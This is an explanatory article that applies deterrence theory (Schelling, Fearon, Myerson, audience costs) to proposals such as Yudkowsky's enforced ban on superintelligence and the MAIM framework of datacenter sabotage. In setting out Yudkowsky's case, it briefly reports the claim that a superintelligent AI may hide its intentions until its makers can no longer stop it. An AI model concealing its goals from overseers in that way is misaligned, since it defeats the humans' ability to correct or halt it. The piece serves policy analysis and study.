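# Credible commitment in AI governance: does declaring a response in advance prevent the act?

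## What a declared response is and why it is proposed for AI

A declared response is an action that a party says in advance it will take if another party does a named thing. Tax offices, schools and armies all use them. Over the past few years, several writers have proposed that governments declare they will stop any attempt at the most dangerous kind of AI project, by force if necessary. This is usually a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all mental tasks. Some of these writers expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, while others worry more that it would put one government in charge of all the rest.

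The proposals are appealing because of the claim that if powerful states say plainly they would destroy a prohibited AI project, nobody will build one and no attack will take place. This combines the claim that the declaration prevents the forbidden act (building the project) with the claim that it therefore prevents the declared response (the attack).

A declaration can prevent most prohibited projects and still lead to an attack. Suppose ten governments would each start a prohibited project if nobody objected, and a declaration deters nine of them. The declaring states then have one project to attack. If they would have attacked none without the declaration, it has led to one extra attack. If they would have attacked all ten anyway, it has prevented nine. They may also mistake a harmless datacenter for a prohibited one and attack it even though it broke no rule.

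### The vocabulary of threats

Most of the terms for analyzing declared responses come from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear threats for much of the Cold War and later won the Nobel Prize for his work in game theory. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treats threats and commitments as a kind of bargaining, and *Arms and Influence* (1966) extends the analysis to military force. Commentators on AI still draw on his work. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* uses his image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches, to describe the race between AI companies and between the United States and China.

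Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by making them expect it to fail or to bring consequences that outweigh the gain. For example, a sign in a private parking lot may warn that cars without a permit will be towed. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, means using a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing, as when a landlord tells a tenant three months behind on the rent to pay by Friday or leave. Schelling thought compellence was harder. A driver who stays out of the lot gives up little and nobody notices, whereas the tenant has to act by a deadline, in full view of the landlord. With AI, a declared response can deter if it reaches governments before any of them has started building a datacenter, but once a government's datacenter is running, the same declaration has to compel.

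A threat, in the strict sense, is a declared response that the speaker would rather not carry out once the forbidden act has happened. A mother who says that one more fight in the back seat will end the vacation is making a threat, because she will still want the vacation after the fight. A warning is a declared response that the speaker would want to carry out anyway. A lifeguard who tells swimmers that he will clear the water at the first lightning is giving a warning, because he is only informing them of what he would do regardless. If a threat fails to prevent the act, the speaker has to choose between carrying out an unwanted response and getting a reputation for bluffing, a choice that a failed warning does not create.

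Credibility is how probable the other side thinks it is that the speaker will follow through. If students think there is a 60% chance that their teacher will dock marks for a late essay, her credibility on that point is 0.6, whatever she privately intends. One way to raise credibility is commitment, which means taking a step that makes it impossible to back out, or that penalizes the speaker for doing so. For example, some shops put a time lock on the safe and post a notice about it, so that a robber who reads the notice knows the clerk cannot open the safe, even under threat.

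Glenn Snyder, a political scientist who wrote on deterrence around the same time as Schelling, distinguished denial from punishment. Denial makes the forbidden act fail, while punishment harms the actor in some other way even if the act succeeds. For example, a heavy lock protects a bicycle by denial, and a camera that helps the police find the thief protects it by punishment.

Every such scheme also needs assurance, a stated or implied promise that those who comply will not be harmed. If the owner of the parking lot tows every car, even those with permits, his sign gives nobody a reason to buy one. The scheme also needs a red line, a stated point that triggers the response when crossed, and drivers have to be able to tell which side of it they are on.

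### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superintelligence long before the subject drew wide attention. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little, and he published his alternative in TIME. Over the next two days he added notes clarifying what he meant. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), from April 2026, gives the fullest account of the kind of force he has in mind. His argument across these texts is as follows.

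The proposal starts from the claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence by methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Engineers make a modern AI by writing a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want, and nobody can read what the numbers mean. Engineers ordinarily overcome such ignorance by trial and error. Yudkowsky thinks this will not work once the system is much smarter than its makers, since it may hide its intentions until they can no longer stop it, and they would get no second try. He and Nate Soares argued the point at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book, namely that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys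 us as a side effect, and that all existing plans for preventing this will fail. Many people dispute these premises. Kraus (2025) reviewed the same book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and regarded the matter as open.

On this view, distance gives no protection. If datacenters were legal only in Iceland, a superintelligence built there would still kill people everywhere else. A partial ban would not bring a partial benefit either. Closing one coal plant keeps some carbon out of the air, but Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5 percent of people. Going after particular people or firms would achieve no more than that. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the laboratory, its parent company would replace him, and if a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy its chips.

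So the ban has to cover the whole world. The 2023 version would shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lower the cap as training methods improve, and track every advanced chip sold, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The 2026 version would gather the specialized chips into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision.

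A government may refuse to join the agreement, or may join and cheat. Yudkowsky proposes that the alliance announce its intent to strike outsiders, though he concedes that this would be extraordinary and that most international agreements bind only their signatories. If a country outside the agreement is assembling a large cluster, he wrote in 2023, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He thinks they should be willing even if the country has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in reply.

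He argues that the declaration would be credible because the coalition's members would mean it. A government that believes a datacenter may kill its whole population would rather risk retaliation than let the work continue. In Schelling's terms, this makes the declaration a warning, at least if the coalition holds that belief.

A state prepared to act still has to declare its response in advance, and Yudkowsky's follow-up of March 31, 2023 uses a hypothetical to explain why. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believe that a large computing cluster could annihilate them, and Russia starts to build one. Russia promises to answer any conventional attack with nuclear weapons and assumes that this will make the allies back down. The allies think the danger leaves them no choice and strike anyway. Each side has acted sensibly on what it believed, and the result is a nuclear war that a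 plain statement beforehand might have prevented. Yudkowsky adds that the allies should speak plainly even if they are wrong about the danger, because Russia needs to know how they will act. He attributes both world wars, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, to similar misreadings.

Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears disagree that the threat to strike datacenters has to be stated aloud. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the interviewer asked whether America should get some bombs ready in case datacenters go rogue. Jeremie Harris named this as a point of disagreement with Yudkowsky: "Certain things don't have to be said." The brothers do want the United States to have enforcement tools ready for a future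 deal with China, but they seem to doubt that a capable rival needs to hear about them.

### Force that people can see coming

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky writes that the force behind such a ban should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." His model is ordinary law. A citizen in a well-run country knows that the state will eventually use force on people who refuse to pay tax, and that paying keeps the police away. Yudkowsky grants that such force can serve unjust laws, but he distinguishes law from banditry because people can learn the rules and the short list of bodies that enforce them, and can then live so that the force is never used on them.

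A coalition can make its response "predictable" and "avoidable" on its own, by writing the rule clearly and leaving a safe way to comply. For the response to be "predicted" and "avoided," the people under the rule must notice it, believe it and choose to comply, which the coalition cannot do for them. The claim that nobody will ever need to use the force depends on their doing so.

A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted the ideal of predictable punishment but objected to equating it with punishment by states. The commenter pointed out that governments also punish capriciously, for instance by making exceptions to their own rules or choosing whom to prosecute.

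In his note of March 30, 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that threatening force and never having to use it is not very different, morally, from using it. He attributes that attitude to the novelist Robert Heinlein and contrasts it with that of George Orwell, who, as Yudkowsky reads him, cared more about how many people actually died. He thinks each has a point. He says both men wanted writers to be honest that law rests on force, and he gives this as a reason for having mentioned airstrikes.

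People have often misquoted him because of that candor. The nuclear risk in the 2023 article is that the other country fires first, after a conventional attack on its datacenter. He did not propose a nuclear strike on anyone, and he has said repeatedly that the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons should stand. In the 2026 essay, which discusses a Molotov cocktail thrown at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he argues at length against private attacks on AI companies. He says they would not work, because the industry replaces whoever it loses, that they turn the public against the cause, and that nobody can predict or avoid such violence. The government strike he describes would protect a ban already in place and obeyed by nearly everyone, and he did not ask any government to start bombing the datacenters of 2023. Nor did he expect, in 2023, that governments would adopt any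 of what he proposed.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The other main proposal starts from rivalry between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) described a standoff they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The acronym echoes MAD, mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

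Under MAIM the major powers, chiefly the United States and China in the paper, threaten each other. The forbidden act is an aggressive bid by one state for sole dominance through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a bid endangers every other state however it turns out. If the state loses control of its system, the system may kill people everywhere, and if it keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly, with weapons so far ahead of anyone else's that its rivals survive only if it lets them.

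The quickest way to either outcome is what they call an intelligence recursion, fully automated AI research in which AI systems build their successors. As a rough illustration, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human pace, all working around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think a state that ran this process at full speed would probably lose control of it, and that fear of falling behind might push governments to try it anyway.

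Rivals would not wait to find out, the argument continues. They would disable the project, and could escalate in steps. The first step is espionage, to learn what the project is. Next come covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on datacenters or the power plants that feed them, in that order. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attack will probably be unnecessary. Nearly all the steps work by denial, since they aim to make the project fail, and only the last adds punishment. MAD relied on punishment, threatening the attacker's cities without trying to stop the attack itself.

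Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as advice and partly as a description of the great powers' current situation. Large AI projects are hard to hide and, they argue, hard to protect. Burying a datacenter could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. A state that seeks a monopoly should therefore expect to lose its project before finishing it. For this to deter states, governments need to recognize the situation, but they don't need to negotiate a lengthy treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, nobody could verify compliance, and "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged."

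The standoff could still go wrong, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to make it more stable. They want governments to explain the steps of the escalation ladder to one another, build large datacenters far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They also want datacenters open to inspection, so that rivals can tell a bid for superintelligence from a datacenter that runs consumer chatbots. The agreement not to fortify is modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, so that each stayed open to the other's retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that threats would restrain terrorists or small pariah states, so they leave these out of the scheme and would rather keep the chips out of their hands.

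In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article for a general audience published the same month, they emphasized the declaration itself. They wrote that the United States must make clear that any rival's destabilizing AI project "will provoke retaliation."

By 2026 the steps of the ladder had appeared in mainstream Washington work on China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, examines how US-Chinese rivalry would change if either country built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's author, Jacob Stokes, on what the United States might do if China got there first. He lists sabotage, by infiltration or cyberattack, and then missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. These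 are options for a government that is behind, and they won't deter anyone until someone in authority adopts them and tells Beijing.

### A coalition with a ban, or rivals on watch

Both proposals would have governments say that they will wreck certain AI projects, but they differ in whether those governments accept the same limits themselves. Members of Yudkowsky's coalition would give up large training runs, their militaries included, and he wants China to see that the United States is not after an advantage. MAIM has no such common rule. Each state judges for itself which foreign projects it cannot tolerate, and one alarmed rival is enough to bring on sabotage. Below that point, Hendrycks and colleagues want their own country to compete hard, including in chip manufacturing and military AI.

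The targets differ as well. Yudkowsky's example of a government that defies the ban is North Korea, which Washington and Beijing would jointly tell to shut down its datacenter or lose it. The datacenter would already exist, so the threat would have to compel a shutdown rather than deter construction. Under MAIM, Washington and Beijing are each other's targets. TechRadar asked, as an objection to Stokes, whether China would then be justified in bombing American datacenters to preserve itself. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that Xi Jinping would threaten sabotage if an American monopoly were close, and their scheme depends on it.

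The two proposals also differ in what a government would have to do to be left alone. Under the ban, it would put its chips under international supervision, and it could read in the treaty what the members expect of it. Under MAIM, it would have to satisfy each rival that its projects are harmless, and the rivals may not agree on what counts as harmless. The ban has no end date, and Yudkowsky thought in 2023 that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want their standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage will push states toward inspections and, in time, toward a safer way of building more capable systems.

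Yudkowsky's proposal depends more on the declaration itself than MAIM does. An outside government can probably see that the coalition has bombers, but it cannot easily see how frightened the coalition is, and if nobody tells it, it may go ahead and build. Under MAIM, the ability to spy on and disrupt a rival's project exists whether or not anyone mentions it. Hendrycks and colleagues still want each side's readiness to use that ability to be common knowledge, partly for deterrence and partly so that a government that discovers a cyberattack on its largest datacenter does not mistake it for the start of a general war.

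## How a declaration changes the other side's choice

A government considering a prohibited AI project has to weigh what it would gain from the project against what it might lose from the declared response. A declaration can deter it only by changing that comparison. A simple game can model this choice: a rival decides whether to start a project, and a declarer has said it will respond if the rival does. The game leaves out much that matters in practice, such as the rival's ability to retaliate, but it is enough to show when a declaration could work and when no declaration could.

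### The rival's threshold

Suppose the finished project is worth G to the rival and staying out is worth nothing. If the rival starts, it expects the declared response with probability q, which is the declarer's credibility. The response stops the project with probability s, which measures denial. It also inflicts a loss L on the rival, which measures punishment and includes wrecked buildings, lost trade and any other harm.

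When no response comes, the rival gains G. When one does come, the rival still gets its project with probability 1 − s, but it loses L either way. On average, starting brings

(1 − q)G + q[(1 − s)G − L] = G − q(sG + L).

The rival holds back if this is negative, which happens when

q > G / (sG + L).

The denominator is the rival's average loss from a response: sG for the chance of losing the project, plus L for everything else.

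If a project is worth 100 to a rival, and the response always stops it and imposes a further loss of 150, the threshold is 100/(100 + 150), or 0.4. The rival stays out if it thinks the response is more than 40% likely. If the project is instead worth 1,000 and the response stops it only 30% of the time, with the same loss of 150, the threshold is 1000/(300 + 150), or about 2.2, which is higher than any probability can be. Even a rival that is certain of the response expects to gain 550 by going ahead, so the declarer cannot deter it by sounding more determined. The declarer would have to raise the loss above 700 or find a response that works more than 85% of the time.

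If the response only stops the project, L is zero and the threshold is 1/s, which never falls below 1, so the rival may as well try. Real projects take money and years of work, which count toward L when a response destroys them. MAIM relies mostly on denial, so its deterrent effect depends largely on how much the rival minds losing that investment.

At the other extreme, a response that only punishes has s equal to zero, so the rival holds back if qL is greater than G. Doubling the penalty then has the same effect as doubling its probability. But *Imprisonment and Crime* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2011) found little reliable evidence that harsher sentences deter much crime, and strong evidence that more certain punishment does. Governments may respond differently from criminals, but if they don't, q deserves more weight than the formula gives it.

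The calculation so far assumes the rival is certain to be safe if it stays out. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018), the economist Roger Myerson argues that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability that the declarer carries it out after a provocation, minus the probability that it does so without one. If the second probability is r, a rival that stays out expects to lose rL, and the threshold rises to (G + rL)/(sG + L). In the first example, a 20% chance of suffering the same loss despite complying raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.52, and a 50% chance raises it to 0.7.

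Myerson applies this to unpredictability, which some people consider a strength. A declarer may want to hide when and where it would attack, but hiding what would provoke an attack raises r along with q. He also thinks the most powerful countries find it easier to convince others that they will fight than that they will hold back.

### The declarer's choice

The rival's estimate of q should depend on what the declarer would actually want to do. Suppose the finished project would do the declarer harm worth H, and responding would do it harm worth C. The response works with probability s, so it prevents harm worth sH on average, and the declarer responds only if sH is greater than C.

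Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, settling the last move first and then asking what an earlier player who foresees it would do. Suppose the response always works but leaves the declarer 200 worse off. A declarer facing harm of 300 will respond, so the rival, foreseeing this, puts q at 1 and stays out. If the harm is only 120, the declarer will put up with it because responding would be worse, so the rival puts q at zero and starts.

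If both sides know each other's preferences, a declaration doesn't change the rival's choice, because the rival can already work out whether the declarer would carry out the response. The declaration is unnecessary if the declarer would prefer to respond, and the rival won't believe it otherwise. Schelling gives the example of a man who threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion knows that he won't, unless he has somehow left himself no choice.

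The second declarer needs a commitment. If backing down carries a penalty P, such as a lost reputation or angry voters, the declarer will respond when sH + P is greater than C. In the example, 120 + P must exceed 200, so any penalty above 80 turns the bluff into a credible threat. A penalty of 50 would achieve nothing, because the rival could see that the declarer would rather accept the penalty than respond.

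### When words alone can inform

In practice a rival rarely knows how much harm the declarer expects. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the declarer is frightened and expects harm H of 300, and a 70% chance that the declarer is calm and expects H of 120. The rival therefore puts q at 0.3, below its threshold of 0.4, and starts. If the declarer turns out to be frightened, it responds, and the declarer loses 200 and the rival 150. Both would have been better off if the rival had known, so a frightened declarer has reason to say that it is frightened, but it is hard to make the rival believe it.

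Cheap talk is economists' term for statements that are free to make and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, to show when such statements are informative. If Sally would be miserable in a job that did not suit her ability, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and her employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody checks her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so her employer learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true.

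A declared response fails this test. The frightened declarer and the calm one both want the rival to stay out, so both want it to believe they will respond. Since both would say the same thing, the rival learns nothing from hearing it and still puts q at 0.3. Farrell and Rabin's second test is whether a speaker who thinks the listener believes it would then want to do what it said. The calm declarer fails that test too, because once the rival has started, responding would still leave it worse off than not responding. Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less, and to doubt one another less, than game theory suggests they should.

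When the two sides' interests partly align, a declaration can convey partial information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows something the listener does not and wants the listener to overestimate it somewhat. Applied to a declaration, a standard version of their model places the declarer's fear on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at first. The rival limits its project in proportion to its estimate of that fear, and the declarer wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high.

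Two vague messages can work in this setting where an exact report cannot, because the rival would discount an exact report and the declarer would inflate it to compensate. Suppose "low" means a fear below 0.3 and "high" means one above it. The rival then acts on the middle of the range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. A declarer whose fear is 0.2 would like the rival to believe 0.3. It honestly says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, so "high" would exaggerate its fear by too much. As the wish to exaggerate grows, the messages have to get vaguer, and in this version they carry no information once the declarer wants to add 0.25 or more.

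This fits allies and trading partners better than enemies. Schelling doubted that words from an adversary carry much weight, and many scholars of international relations have agreed. The political scientist Robert Trager disagreed in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), which starts from an exchange in the autumn of 1876. Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Germany replied, privately and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. No German voters heard this, and the wording was too vague to embarrass Bismarck much if he later did nothing. Russia nevertheless expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary from then on. One Russian diplomat gave Bismarck's message as the reason Russia dropped the idea of war.

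Trager's explanation is that the message was risky to send. Both governments knew that even a hint of a threat might drive Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy. If Germany had cared little about Austria-Hungary, it would not have taken that risk. More generally, a country may respond to a threat it believes by arming, changing its alliances or striking first. A bluffer has less reason to accept those dangers than a government that intends to carry out its threat.

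The game can include a simple version of this. Suppose that when the rival believes a declaration, the rival's precautions make the declarer lose 150 on average. A frightened declarer that keeps quiet will end up responding and losing 200, so it loses 50 less by speaking. A calm declarer that keeps quiet loses 120, so it would lose 30 more by bluffing successfully. Only frightened declarers speak, so a rival that hears a declaration can safely set q to 1.

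This works only while the declarer loses between 120 and 200 by speaking. Below 120, the calm declarer bluffs too, so the rival again learns nothing from the declaration. Above 200, even the frightened declarer keeps quiet, and the rival triggers a response that a declaration could have prevented. Trager found the same thing in his full model, where wars can begin because a government that is ready to fight hides it to catch the other side unprepared. A government might keep quiet about its willingness to strike datacenters for this reason, as Jeremie Harris prefers, but a rival that would have backed down if warned would then go ahead and build.

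### A frightened coalition and a doubtful rival

Yudkowsky's declared airstrike is a warning only if the coalition is frightened enough to carry it out. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asks the coalition's members to show that their terror of superintelligence is greater than their reluctance to use their armed forces, or sH > C in the game. Schelling notes that a true warning helps both sides because it prevents an outcome neither wants, though the speaker may struggle to prove that it is true. If the coalition isn't frightened enough, it needs a commitment to make the same declaration credible.

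The coalition does not have to be nearly certain that the project would kill everyone for its declaration to count as a warning. To use invented numbers, suppose a strike does the coalition 200 units of harm and carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would do it another 10,000. The expected harm from striking is then 1,200. If extinction counts as 100,000 and a strike is certain to stop the project, the coalition would want to strike whenever it thought the project had more than a 1.2% chance of killing everyone. If a strike works only 30% of the time, the threshold is 4%. Counting the nuclear war as half as bad as extinction raises these thresholds to 5.2% and about 17%. A coalition that put the risk at one in a thousand would be making a threat, because it would not want to strike under any of these assumptions.

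Some members may have this fear while others don't, and a new government may not share its predecessor's view. A declaration that starts as a warning could therefore become a threat after an election, even if its wording stays the same. The rival has to guess what the people who control the aircraft will believe when they decide whether to use them.

"The Art of Commitment," a chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, also helps explain why outsiders may find such a declaration strange. Schelling writes that some threats are "inherently persuasive," others have to be made persuasive, and some are bound to look like bluffs. As a rough rule, he counts threats to defend a country's own territory as inherently persuasive, but not threats over most things abroad. Yudkowsky's coalition regards a datacenter on another continent as a danger to its own cities. A rival that thinks superintelligence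 is safe sees the datacenter as just another foreign building, so a promise to risk war over it looks like a bluff.

A rival that doesn't share the coalition's fear can still be deterred if it believes the coalition feels it. But a government that finds the danger far-fetched will probably look for another motive first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names one, the fear that another state will gain a strategic advantage. A rival that suspects this motive may still expect an attack, so q can stay high. But it will also suspect that the coalition wants to keep it weak and that complying will bring further demands. Myerson warns that a government in this position may decide to fight now rather than keep giving way.

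How the coalition treats its own projects is some evidence of its motive, and Yudkowsky's ban would bind its members' own militaries. Suppose the rival starts with a 30% belief that the coalition is frightened of extinction and assumes, for simplicity, that only a frightened coalition would strike. Suppose too that a frightened coalition would give up its own large training runs 90% of the time, and one that was only protecting its lead would do so 10% of the time. The rival should then raise its estimate that the coalition is frightened to 79% if the members shut down their own clusters, and lower it to about 5% if they keep building. Governments under MAIM send no such signal because they keep competing.

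A declaration could also change how much the rival wants the project. Suppose the rival values a safe superintelligence at 1,000 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 9,000. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the project is worth 500 on average, and the weak response in the second example still can't deter it. At 9% the project is worth only 100, and the threshold falls to 0.56. At 10% it is worth nothing, so no threat is needed. If several powerful governments are prepared to risk a war over the danger, the rival might reasonably wonder whether they know something it doesn't, or it might conclude that they are wrong.

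### Whether declaring leads to fewer attacks

The chance of an attack is the chance that a rival starts a project multiplied by the chance that the declarer then responds by attacking. Suppose that without a declaration these chances are 0.6 and 0.3, so the chance of an attack is 0.18. Suppose a public declaration then commits the declarer, raising the chance of a response to 0.9. If the declaration cuts the chance of a project to 0.1, the chance of an attack falls to 0.09. If it cuts the chance of a project only to 0.4, the chance of an attack rises to 0.36. Because the declaration triples the chance of a response, it makes an attack less likely only if it cuts the chance of a project by more than two thirds.

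The rival's threshold helps show which of these to expect. Solving the inequality for G shows that a rival holds back if its project is worth less than qL/(1 − qs). Of ten hypothetical rivals, four value a project at 20, two at 100, three at 1,000 and one at 2,000. Each would lose 150 from the response, as before, and each judges the chance of a response correctly.

| How often the response stops a project | Declared? | Chance of response | Rivals that start | Average number of attacks | Average number of finished projects |
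|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | No | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Always | Yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 30% of the time | No | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 30% of the time | Yes | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The same declaration halves the number of attacks when the response is reliable and doubles it when the response usually fails. Rivals that value the project at 1,000 start anyway if they have a good chance of finishing it. Even then, the declaration nearly halves the number of finished projects. A government that fears those projects more than it dislikes attacking them might accept the extra attacks, but it couldn't also claim that force would never be needed.

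A weak commitment can be worse than none. If the response always works but the declaration raises the probability of a response only to 0.7, four rivals still start, and the declarer carries out 2.8 attacks on average, more than if it had said nothing. Mark Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice, describes a similar pattern in crime policy. As the punishment for each crime grows, total punishment first rises and then falls, so very lenient and very severe penalties can both result in little punishment overall.

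The results improve if the declaration is a warning, because a coalition that would respond with probability 0.9 anyway does not become more likely to respond by saying so. Suppose the ten rivals wrongly think the probability is 0.3. Six of them start, and the coalition carries out 5.4 attacks on average. If it convinces them of the true probability, the average falls to 0.9 attacks with a reliable response and 3.6 with an unreliable one. In this version of the game, a warning reduces attacks as long as it deters at least one rival, whereas a threat must deter enough rivals to offset the commitment's higher probability of a response.

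More enforcement can lead to less force in another way. Resources for punishment are limited, so the more people break a rule, the less likely each of them is to be punished. In *The dynamics of deterrence* (2009), Kleiman and Kilmer found that if offenders are sufficiently deterrable, making punishment more likely can move them from many violations to few, and reduce the amount of punishment inflicted. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a summary for general readers, Kleiman adds that even a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if it is enough to cause this shift.

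Suppose that, in the example of the ten rivals, the coalition's strikes always work but it can manage only two at once. If six rivals start, each faces a one-in-three chance of a strike, which is low enough for all six to carry on, and the coalition attacks twice. If nobody has started, a lone newcomer is sure to be hit, so everybody stays out and the coalition attacks nobody. Raising the capacity to four strikes is enough to make the six stop. The two that value a project at 100 give up first, and the other four then give up because the coalition can hit them all. The coalition can then return to a capacity of two without any rival starting again, provided the four keener rivals don't all start together. If they did, each would face an even chance of a strike and would find the project worth the risk.

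## What makes a declaration believed

A government that is bluffing can make the same declaration as one that means it, so a declaration alone is not enough to convince a rival. A government can make its declaration more believable by spending money on preparations, staking its leader's career on the promise, or pointing to how it responded the last time someone ignored such a declaration. Political scientists have argued over these methods since Schelling's time, mostly with Cold War crises in mind, and the evidence that some of them work is much weaker than the theory behind them.

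### Paying now or paying for backing down

A mattress company can show that it believes in its product by buying expensive advertising, which costs the same whether or not the mattresses last, or by offering a ten-year guarantee, which costs little unless they fall apart. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon made a similar distinction for governments. A leader sinks costs by spending money he will not get back, for example to mobilize troops. He ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he does not do what he said.

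In the earlier game, if the rival starts its project, the frightened declarer responds and loses 200, while the calm one tolerates the project and loses 120. Suppose a declarer visibly spends 150 on satellites and aircraft for finding and striking datacenters. The rival can conclude that it is frightened, because a calm declarer would rather lose 120 to the project than spend 150 to prevent it. The frightened declarer ends up 50 better off if the spending deters the rival, because it loses 150 instead of 200.

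Tying hands brings no penalty if it deters the rival. In the earlier game, a penalty above 80 for backing down was enough to make even the calm declarer respond. Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands where they can, although it makes war more likely.

Military preparations can also change what the declarer wants to do. If the new aircraft cut the cost of a strike from 200 to 110, a calm declarer that expects harm of 120 will want to strike. The rival should raise q for that reason alone.

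The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) that governments mostly ignore Fearon's advice because they fear being dragged into the wrong war far more than they fear that rivals will doubt them. They prefer to sink costs, which adds some credibility and leaves them free to stay out. When they do tie their hands, they tie them as loosely as they can. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets a member stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. Under NATO's mutual defense clause, for example, each member promises to take "such action as it deems necessary."

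Yudkowsky's ban would need members willing to bomb a datacenter in a nuclear-armed country. If Reiter is right, governments negotiating such a treaty would probably insist on similar wording, and a rival would notice. The members could make their commitment somewhat more believable by sinking costs, such as the income lost by closing their own largest clusters. But a member can reopen a cluster, so the rival would have to keep checking.

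### Leaders who would pay for bluffing

The best-known way for a leader to commit himself to a threat is to make it in public. An audience cost is the penalty he suffers, at home or abroad, for backing down. Suppose a president has promised to strike a datacenter if a rival switches it on. Striking would leave him 50 units worse off and letting the project run would leave him 40 units worse off, so without an audience cost he would back down. An audience cost above 10 would make striking the better choice, and a rival that understands this has reason to believe the promise.

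Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models audience costs as growing while a public confrontation continues. If the president's audience cost starts at zero and rises by 2 a week, he can back down in the first few weeks but is locked in by the sixth. The rival's leader may face audience costs too. If both leaders become locked in before either learns how determined the other is, they fight, even if one of them would have given way in the first week.

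Michael Tomz tested whether voters impose such a cost, using survey experiments reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbor. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that he threatened to push the invaders back and then sent no troops. The invaders won in both versions. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Tomz found a cost under a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down. People who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence.

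These results establish that voters dislike an empty threat more than no threat, but not that a president would rather fight than back down after making a threat, which is what matters to a rival. In the numerical example, Tomz's result would show that the audience cost is above zero, but the rival needs to know whether it is above 10. Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out this gap in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* and ran two large survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome, including war.

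Kertzer and Brutger (2016) raised a different problem. A president who bluffs has both threatened a war and broken his word, while a president who stays out has done neither. Some voters may be punishing the bluffer for the threat itself. They would be no happier if he carried it out, so their disapproval gives him no reason to act.

Surveys also tell people directly that a leader broke a promise, which the news may not do. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, therefore looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945. They chose cases that should have suited the theory and found hardly any such costs. (This is Jack Snyder, not the Glenn Snyder who distinguished denial from punishment.) The study found no case in which a public that had opposed using force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public had usually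 wanted a hard line before the leader spoke, so it is hard to tell whether people objected to the bluff or to the weak policy.

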